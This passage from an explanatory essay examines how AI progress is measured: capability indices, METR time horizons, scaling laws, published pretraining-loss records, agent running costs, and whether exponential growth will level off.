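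The ECI is meant to correct for these distortions. Lewis compares it to an intelligence quotient (IQ). Designers of classical IQ tests rank people by their scores, then assign numbers so that the results form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 therefore equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition. The function σ sets the ECI's intervals in much the same way. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a jump of 10 points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the index. In an early result that fits badly with this, Ho and colleagues measured the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump seem less impressive, or that their data on older models were too sparse.

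The exact choice of curve matters fairly little. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). Lewis agrees that such a change would not alter the broad trend. The assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope, is more doubtful, because there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all do so. Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

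Schools have a similar problem measuring how much pupils learn from year to year, because they can't give seven-year-olds and school leavers the same test. Researchers link easier tests to harder ones, and the results depend on how they do it. According to the tutorial *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, psychologist Louis Thurstone's older method shrinks the gap between two year groups by a factor that depends on how much pupils' abilities vary. If the standard deviation of ability is one unit, the gap shrinks by about half. If the spread is the same in every year group, the method only changes the unit. But if older pupils vary more than younger ones, the same pupils can seem to progress steadily by one method and slow down by the other.

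AI progress is also hard to measure because people design benchmarks around current models. A benchmark that every model fails or every model passes is useless for comparing them, so designers aim for tasks that today's best models can partly do. If capability gains were shrinking while each new benchmark separated models more finely than the last, the gains in score could look as large as before. In principle, the formula can distinguish this from steady progress, but only by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same curve, which is doubtful.

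Lewis then imagines a set of benchmarks that avoid this defect by all having the same slope. An extra unit of capability would multiply a model's odds of answering correctly by the same factor on every question, just as an extra 100 Elo points multiply a chess player's odds by the same factor against any opponent. This would be a true interval scale, but only for answering test questions. That limitation hardly matters in chess, where being good mostly means winning games, but being good at mathematics or at running a warehouse is not the same as answering questions about it.

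Time horizons avoid several of these problems, since hours have a true zero and people care about them. But Lewis objects that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. An adult recalls an answer from the multiplication tables at once, but might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem from a doctoral examination in mathematics. Psychologists who time people on tests often find that a less able person takes a constant multiple of a more able person's time. If human times do rise exponentially with difficulty, AI that improves by equal steps will have exponentially growing horizons because of how long people take, not because of how AI improves. METR's data are consistent with this, since a model's horizon roughly doubles with each further 6% of METR's tasks that it can do.

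To show that horizons cannot be proportional to capability, Lewis compares two models that Anthropic released about ten weeks apart. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes (METR's first figure on the revised suite was 320), and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute step between them would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same step is 5 points, compared with about 24 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

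Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, since measurements at the top of METR's range are very uncertain. But better data would not remove the problem, because any quantity that doubles regularly gains as much in each doubling time as in its entire previous history. The same is true of a company's revenue if it doubles every year, and that revenue is still growing exponentially. The comparison is therefore a good argument against treating hours as a measure of capability in general, but not against the claim that hours are growing exponentially.

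### Whether progress sped up in 2024, or the tests changed

Scales matter most when people claim that progress has accelerated. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year on their capability scale before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) followed with a stricter test. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another consisted of two separate lines,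 one for reasoning models and one for all others.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its error in predicting results from the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

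On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the data don't determine an exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration.

METR's data follow two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so horizons grew exponentially both before and after reasoning models arrived, with a shorter doubling time afterwards. In an update with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found the same pattern in the ECI, which rose 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models and 14 for the best reasoning models. At 5 points per doubling, the doubling times are ten months and 4.3 months. The reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 lie close to a straight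 line, so the index showed no second acceleration by then. The data end too early for a fair test of Amodei's claim that progress has become much faster since the summer.

Lewis offers another explanation for the bend of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were good at. The general scale may have come to give these skills more weight, making the same progress look faster. In the ECI's data, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

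METR's suite may have a similar break between two kinds of task. Its easiest quarter consists mostly of single software actions that take seconds, while most of the rest are longer tasks with many steps. Small gains in reliability per step matter more on long tasks, so the long tasks should separate models more sharply. The models' progress on the suite sped up just as they passed the 25% mark. Lewis also describes an odd result that such a break would explain. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the single fitted curve is no longer a compromise between two sets of tasks.

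WeirdML's results fit both explanations. It is a single benchmark, so on Lewis's account no change of tests could have produced a bend. Epoch AI points out that developers have not trained models for WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools, and that it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a bend reliably. The timing of the bends in other measures doesn't show which explanation is right either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the ECI's bend to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the bend in METR's horizons to October, one month after it.

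Lewis calls the case for this explanation far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may separate models better, in which case the formula has already corrected for their steeper slopes. A cleaner test would use one fixed set of tasks, hard enough for the newest models and easy enough for those of 2023, and check whether the bend remains. Few benchmarks span that range, which is why researchers started joining them. Until someone runs such a test, the change of pace in 2024 is less certain than the growth itself. Even if the acceleration is real, it might be confined to mathematics and programming, where models are easiest to train by reinforcement learning because software can check their answers.

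### Naming the unit

Few people seem to defend the view that Lewis attacks, and one reply to the essay reports that almost everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. Another reply questions whether temperature is as simple as the comparison suggests. Cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, and for some purposes the step from 10 to 100 kelvin might count as equal to the one from 100 to 1,000. Engineers manage without settling this because they choose measurements that predict the results they need and keep checking that the predictions hold. AI researchers can do the same with narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to finish a task that takes a skilled person a week.

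*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) argues that the slopes and bends of a chart don't reflect anything real unless the scores have natural units, and most scores don't. Lizka would rather track specific milestones, compare sample outputs from older and newer models, or measure how much people use AI and what they will pay for it. This evidence arrives later and is harder to collect, but it concerns things people care about.

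Lewis also considers money the least bad unit. The price customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, but not how much more capable the model is. Money is also a limited guide to the future. A reader who likes revenue as a measure notes that, on the current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

The first premise of the claim about organisations, that AI capability grows exponentially, therefore can't be checked without a unit. There is good evidence that horizons on METR's software tasks, measured in hours, have grown exponentially, but the same progress is linear in ECI points and S-shaped in percentage scores.

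For a firm, the useful unit is usually something it already counts, such as errors, hours or costs. Suppose an agent processes invoices and its odds of getting one right rise by a factor of 2.7 every quarter, as in the lower rows of the table. The share it gets right goes from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%, and a manager who watches this number will think progress is slowing. The share that staff have to correct goes from 50% to 27%, 12% and 5%. This share falls almost exponentially, shrinking each quarter by a factor that approaches 2.7. If most of the cost lies in the corrections, the second series is more useful for planning.

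## Scaling laws and what each step of progress costs

The same years of progress look exponential in hours and linear in ECI points. On either scale, developers paid for them with exponentially growing amounts of computing power. Scaling laws, on which Amodei bases the case for exponential progress, describe what that computing power buys in pretraining. A simple version is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

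In the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α), L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. C is the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because text is never fully predictable. The remaining term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

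*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers compute a model's loss. They give the model some words, such as "I really like", and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". If that was 40%, the loss on this word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. They repeat this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and average the results. The average is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

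If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times the computing power.

| Computing power | Reducible loss left if α = 0.05 | Reducible loss left if α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 71% |
| 100 times | 79% | 50% |
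| 1,000 times | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 13% |

The two exponents roughly match those in the two papers that established these laws for language models. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan found an exponent of about 0.05, using a formula without E. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind included E, and their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15. That exponent applies only to the part of the loss above E, so the total loss does not necessarily fall faster. The 2022 paper also showed that developers had been training models that were too large for the amount of text used. Developers still use such laws for planning. According to *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, they train a series of small models at a fraction of the final cost, fit a curve, and use the extrapolation to commit a year of their machines' time.

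### Exponential inputs and steady gains

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Their cost had grown more slowly, about 2.4-fold a year, because a dollar bought more computing power each year. Towards 2030, models trained on two-gigawatt systems might use about 900 times as much computing power in pretraining as GPT-4 did. That would mean growth of 2.6- to 3.9-fold a year since GPT-4's release, a little slower than before. If the scaling exponent α is 0.05, the 900-fold increase would cut the reducible loss by 29%.

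Better algorithms also help by reaching the same result with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which has the same effect as multiplying computing power by 2.8 each year. Combined with 4.5-fold annual growth in actual computing power, this multiplies effective computing power by nearly 13 each year. At α = 0.05, the reducible loss would then fall by 12% a year, instead of 7% from the extra computing power alone.

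These two sources of progress are hard to separate. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements yield large gains only in big training runs. In an invented example, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, saves about 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. An estimate based on small runs would therefore miss most of the gain, while one based on the largest runs would credit the algorithm with a gain that also depended on the growth in computing power.

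People often argue from all this that AI progress is really linear. They assume that capability rises by the same amount each time effective computing power (C) grows tenfold, so that capability = a + b·log C. If developers multiply C by the same factor g every year, log C rises by log g each time, and capability rises in a straight line. On this view, progress is logarithmic in resources and looks fast only because resources have grown so quickly. If C grew 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, capability would still rise steadily, but at about a fifth of the pace.

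The argument holds for the ECI, which has risen in nearly straight lines, but it doesn't establish how progress looks in other units. METR's time horizons have recently grown seven- to tenfold a year. If the computing power used in the largest training runs has kept growing four- to fivefold a year, task length has grown faster than compute. Measured in hours, returns to training compute have not diminished so far, although better algorithms and a growing share of reinforcement learning contributed to this. The argument matters to firms mainly because it implies that the pace of AI progress depends on how fast developers' budgets grow and their algorithms improve, so a customer who merely waits for better models is relying on both.

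### OpenAI's loss record

Developers used to keep the loss of their leading models secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record, although it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only make use of intelligence that models gain by learning to predict an enormous body of text. If so, loss would be the best single guide to progress, and developers could use it to agree on shared safety limits.

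overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column of this table converts each one into the probability that the model typically (as a geometric mean) gave to the correct next token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
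| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The loss fell very unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The loss began to drop with GPT-5.3, early in 2026, and was much lower by GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the record, excluding an internal OpenAI model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts it between four and ten.

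Under the standard law, improvement would have slowed gradually. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year, so each year's reduction is smaller than the last. At fivefold annual growth and α = 0.05, a reducible loss of 1.00 would fall by 0.077 in the first year and by only 0.037 in the tenth. Even for the loss to fall by the same amount each year, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially.

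The law can also be used to estimate how much more effective computing power the change of pace in 2026 would require. Suppose that α is 0.05 and E is zero, as in the 2020 formula. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year takes about 1.6 times the effective computing power, and a fall of 0.156 takes about 45 times. If loss falls seven times as fast, the yearly multiplier is raised to roughly the seventh power. No developer's budget grows 45-fold in a year, so either OpenAI's training became much more efficient, or OpenAI made up for earlier years of using its resources badly, or the chart exaggerates the change.

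gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes the case for catching up. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president described a base model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months then separate Spud from GPT-6.2, which leaves time for the three or four months that outsiders think the largest training runs take. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the hypothesis that any more dramatic explanation has to beat.

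The very slow fall before 2026 supports this view. Computing power across the industry was growing much more than 1.6-fold a year, so OpenAI's base models improved less than the 2020 law predicts for a developer that kept pace. If the drop is a backlog clearing, the average rate over the whole record is a better guide to the future than the rate since February. The fall from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 in 2026 averages about 0.06 a year, which is more than twice the earlier rate but less than half the recent one. How much AI's own help with research contributed is a separate question.

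OpenAI tests its models on a fairly small set of text from its own code, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One worry is that developers now train on more code, which would lower the loss on code without a similar gain elsewhere. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of publicly available models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and found that the three correlated strongly. This makes the worry less serious, although Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's own models.

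OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer needs 10% fewer tokens for the same text, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by about 11% even though the model predicts the text equally well, so GPT-4's 0.91 would become 1.01. This could hide progress after 2023 and make the earlier part of the curve look too flat, but it could not explain why the loss fell so fast in 2026.

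Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat beforehand, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The companies use different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared directly.

### Similar loss, different capability

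Pretraining loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers without reasoning first, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their ECI scores were 127 and 149. Epoch AI puts o3 slightly lower, at 147. METR's time horizon doubles with about every 5 ECI points, so the difference of 20 to 22 points corresponds to tasks 16 to 21 times as long.

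Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so does not affect the base model's loss. Reasoning does not lower it either, because the loss measures only the base model's immediate guess at the next token. As an extreme example, Ivanov describes a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. It has infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

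*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the post that accompanies Anthropic's curve, makes the same point. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. A safety limit based on loss alone would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the time below the limit to find better ways to train.

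The two measures also changed pace in different years. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of comments begun in 2024, attributes that change to OpenAI's models in particular. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell steeply, but the ECI and METR's own capability index showed no matching break. In a research note of 5 December that Techkoll summarises, METR suggests a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. OpenAI's models may have differed over time in how much they owe to that skill and how much to lower loss.

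Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how much progress happens outside pretraining. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date, using 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula explained about 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace did not depend on better pretraining. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading closed models. If it does, a forecast based only on a scaling law for pretraining loss would leave out about half of AI improvement.

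### What it costs to run an agent

Scaling laws for pretraining leave out a cost of reinforcement learning. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, but when a model gets better by thinking for longer, each use costs more. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord therefore asks whether METR's famous chart omits an important factor, the cost of completing the longest tasks.

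Ord estimates that over the seven years of METR's original trend, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. If the cost per token had risen in proportion to model size, the cost of attempting a task would have risen about 400-million-fold, or about 17-fold a year. Large efficiency gains have offset much of this, so the actual increase has to be measured.

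The relevant cost for an employer is the cost per hour of human work replaced. If the length of the tasks agents can complete triples each year and the cost per task also triples, that hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per task rises fivefold each year instead, the hourly cost rises by two-thirds a year, and an agent that starts at a tenth of a person's wage costs as much as the person after four and a half years. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the limit of agents' abilities were rising exponentially, and that for some models they were already close to human costs.

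Later calculations with METR's data, however, suggest that rising spending did not drive the trend. Successive leading models did not cost more, relative to a person, on tasks at their own 50% horizons. Among the tasks that models completed, long ones were no more expensive relative to human labour than short ones. The strongest evidence is that horizons doubled about every three months even when spending on each task was capped at one thirty-second of what a person would cost. Spending more per task might still extend horizons further.

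Low prices only go so far if an agent is unreliable. In Ord's half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of h hours succeeds at a task of t hours with probability 2^(−t/h), so it needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If a person costs w per hour and an attempt costs c per hour of task length, the agent is cheaper as long as

t < h·log₂(w/c)

An agent at one thirty-second of a person's cost is worth using for tasks up to five times its horizon. Halving its price again raises that limit to six times, whereas doubling its horizon doubles the limit. Better reliability therefore extends an agent's range faster than price cuts do. The formula assumes that somebody can recognise a successful attempt at no cost, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. GPT-5 failed some tasks near its limit every time, and paying for more attempts at such tasks is a waste.

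The cost of running a model that reaches a given score on FrontierMath fell five- to tenfold a year, according to an analysis by Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain that responds to Ord and is reported in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). At that rate, a task that costs $100 this year would cost $10 to $20 next year and $1 to $4 the year after. This is compatible with rising costs at the frontier, because a new model can be expensive on tasks that no earlier model could do while last year's tasks become cheap.

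Together, the two trends mean that AI can become able to do a job before it is cheap enough to use. If the first agent able to run a process costs 100 times too much, it becomes affordable after two years if prices fall tenfold a year, and after almost three if they fall fivefold. Most of an organisation's processes need work of a fixed standard, such as matching an invoice to the right order, so falling prices matter more to them than increases in the length of task that the best models can complete. Falling prices make the same process cheaper to run each year, but they do not change how it works.

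## Whether the growth must level off

The second premise of the claim about organisations is that AI capability will keep growing. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because each step has needed more computing power than the last, and no developer can multiply its chips and budget without limit. A firm planning a few years ahead needs to know whether growth will slow within that time.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

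An S-curve is exponential growth with a small term subtracted, as a footnote in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains. For a time horizon h with growth rate k and ceiling K, it follows this equation:

dh/dt = kh − kh²/K

When h is 1% of the ceiling, the second term cancels only 1% of the growth, too little to measure. When h reaches half the ceiling, the term cancels half the growth, and the curve is at its inflection point. An S-curve's ceiling is therefore always twice its height at that point.

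A forecaster who estimates a ceiling before that point has to infer it from a small shortfall below the exponential trend. Suppose the early data fix that trend exactly, and it predicts a horizon of 110 minutes for the newest model. The table shows the ceiling that different measurements of that model's horizon would imply.

| Measured horizon | Shortfall from the exponential | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
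| 109 minutes | 0.9% | 200 hours |
| 105 minutes | 4.5% | 39 hours |
| 100 minutes | 9.1% | 18 hours |
| 95 minutes | 13.6% | 12 hours |

A difference of 14 minutes changes the ceiling by a factor of 17. METR's measurements are much less precise than that. On its first task suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, with a confidence interval of 48 to 165 minutes. METR cites this instability and the lack of any sign that growth is slowing as reasons for not fitting S-curves to its data. Epoch AI's test of eight growth curves didn't include S-curves either, so it could detect an acceleration but not a levelling off.

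A high ceiling may also be reached soon. If horizons grow tenfold a year, they would reach a ceiling 1,000 times above today's level in three years, and one a million times above it in six.

### An S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's own data fit an S-curve that had already passed its inflection. They took the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted this curve:

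h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and the timing. The best fit had its inflection on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve in its original paper, but had placed the inflection far in the future.

The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair. They chose the S-curve's parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a twofold error the same weight for every model. They also scored both curves on the same models they had used for fitting, because there were too few to set some aside for testing.

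When error is measured in minutes, it depends almost entirely on the newest models. For example, a curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of five seconds instead of five minutes would add less than 2 to the mean squared error. The S-curve's good score is therefore evidence about the shape of progress in 2025, but hardly any about the six years before.

Later models can test the fit. On the suite that Ge and colleagues used, o3, released seven weeks before the inflection date, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released a month after it, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The curve should therefore reach about 100 minutes at the inflection, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

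Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model above that level, scoring 289 minutes on the same suite. METR had published a result for it in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the fit doesn't include it. This one result couldn't refute the S-curve, because its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, measured on METR's revised suite. The revision had lengthened the measured horizons of recent models, with the largest increase, 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by 55% too gives about 310 minutes, or 5.2 hours. Even the lower end of the interval that Cotra reports for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is just above that adjusted ceiling. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, five times the adjusted ceiling, although on another set of tasks. Errors in the human timings can't explain why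 models exceeded the fitted ceiling either, because a systematic error would move the ceiling along with the horizons.

The simple S-curve was therefore wrong about where growth would stop. Ge and colleagues had offered it to show how fragile forecasts of continued exponential growth were, not as a firm forecast of their own, and they called such growth plausible. The version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps the claim about the inflection and calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

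### Several S-curves multiplied together

The second model in the paper is more interesting, because it gives a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

The base ability b comes from pretraining and other training that doesn't involve reasoning. The term r is the quality of the model's reasoning, and is zero for models that don't reason. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning is useless without a strong base model and makes a strong one much better. When they modelled both as S-curves, the inflection point fell on 21 November 2024 for base ability, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were levelling off when reasoning models appeared, and reasoning kept the overall curve rising.

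This model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 when exponentials replaced the two S-curves and 512 when splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) replaced them. METR's exponential also had a higher error, 340, but Ge and colleagues say that this comparison is not rigorous, because their model has more parameters.

They also prove a theorem about a simpler case. Take k S-curves of equal steepness, with inflections spaced α apart, and multiply them:

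f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

If α is at least 2, the product has three phases. Before the first inflection it grows like e^(kx), because every factor is still growing exponentially. Between the first and last inflections it stays close to exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), which still rises steeply. After the last inflection it is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple. The table shows three S-curves with inflections at times 4, 8 and 12.

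| Time | S-curves still growing fast | Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.000001% | 0.24 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.69 |
| 14 | 0 | 88% | 5.7 |

At time 10 the product has grown almost eight-million-fold since time 2, and an observer could easily take it for an endless exponential unless they noticed the doubling time lengthening. It goes from 0.24 to 0.69 before the final slowdown, because each S-curve that flattens removes its share of the growth rate. METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024, so the theorem's version of the argument doesn't describe AI progress so far.

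The fitted model can describe faster growth from 2024, because reasoning contributes nothing until then and afterwards adds to the growth rate. Growth made up of successive S-curves can speed up, stay steady or slow down, depending on when new curves start and how steep they are. The shape of past growth isn't enough to tell which will happen next. Ge and colleagues conclude that forecasters should ask whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and that they can answer this only from knowledge of the field.

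Their second model is harder to test than the first, because it agrees with METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026, when that trend reaches five or six hours. In the model, reasoning is then just past its inflection and base ability is almost flat, so the horizon could only a little more than double again, to perhaps 12 hours, or 19 after the 55% adjustment for the change of suite. The 27 hours measured in November is above both figures. This is a rougher test, because the ceiling is an estimate and METR had changed its tasks again, but horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months when, under the model, they should have been levelling off.

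The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a milder slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. A developer that uses 1% of its existing computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by raising the share to half. After that, the amount can grow only about as fast as the developer's total computing power. November's results don't show this slowdown yet, and growth need not stop if it comes. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr guesses very informally that general progress might double capability every six months or so, with training aimed at particular fields, such as software engineering, adding to that.

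### Trends that bent and trends that didn't

Progress made through a series of S-curves can level off when no new technology takes over, as happened with airspeed records and nail-making. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their limits and a better technology replaced them. The last type levelled off at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. A similar series of inventions cut the price of nails by more than 90%, but nail-making has improved little since the middle of the twentieth century.

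The essay's main argument is that people tend to predict too early that a trend will level off. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that additions of solar power would level off, but solar power kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would stabilise, but they kept falling. The essay's list of such mistakes begins with the S-curve of Ge and colleagues. Because these examples were chosen for their failure, they don't show how often a predicted slowdown arrives on time.

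Forecasts of a ceiling work best when somebody understands what causes it. An epidemic slows because it runs out of people to infect, and health officials can estimate how many there are. Nobody has a comparable count for AI. For trends that nobody understands, the essay proposes Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version the essay uses, a trend that is a years old continues for at least t more years with this probability:

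P = a / (a + t)

If AI's growth began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%. The result depends heavily on what counts as the trend, and the essay's rule is to count from the last change of shape. The faster pace dates from about the autumn of 2024, so it is a little over two years old, and the chance that it changes within two more years is almost 50%. By this rule, a firm can be fairly confident that AI will keep improving exponentially for some years, but much less confident about the doubling time. If the pace changes, it could also speed up further.

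joelbkr, who works on time horizons at METR, gives a more practical reason for trusting the trend. Most people who now extrapolate straight lines on logarithmic charts began as sceptics, joelbkr writes, and changed their minds when the lines predicted events better than their own guesses did. That is a good record, but every trend that eventually bends has one until it does.

### What could run out

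Electricity and chips both limit computing power. At the low end of Epoch AI's projection for 2030, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 2.6-fold a year instead of about 4.5-fold. If progress depends entirely on that growth rate, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 5.7 months. Growth would be markedly slower by 2030 but still exponential.

joelbkr and two co-authors modelled such a slowdown and found that it could delay AI milestones substantially. They assumed that better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments, which joelbkr concedes may be too strong. joelbkr now suspects that remarkable milestones will arrive before any shortage has time to matter.

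Chips were already scarce in the spring of 2026. The price of renting computing power had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it rose by 30% in four months. He estimates that all the world's AI chips could do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. A shortage like this affects customers before it stops progress, because developers can reserve chips for training and charge more for everything else. A firm's AI bills could therefore rise in the same year that the models improve.

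Money will run short later, but it is easier to estimate when. If the cost of the largest training runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, a developer that spends $1 billion on a run this year will spend $80 billion on one in five years and more than $1 trillion on one in eight. Revenue has so far grown faster than training costs. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But growth as fast as Anthropic's must slow before the end of the decade, or the company's revenue would exceed the output of the world economy. Training budgets could keep growing for a while after that, until they reach the most that customers and investors will pay.

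Training data is the limit whose timing is hardest to predict. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers keep finding new ways to generate data when the existing supply looks exhausted, and that nobody knows how long they can keep doing so.

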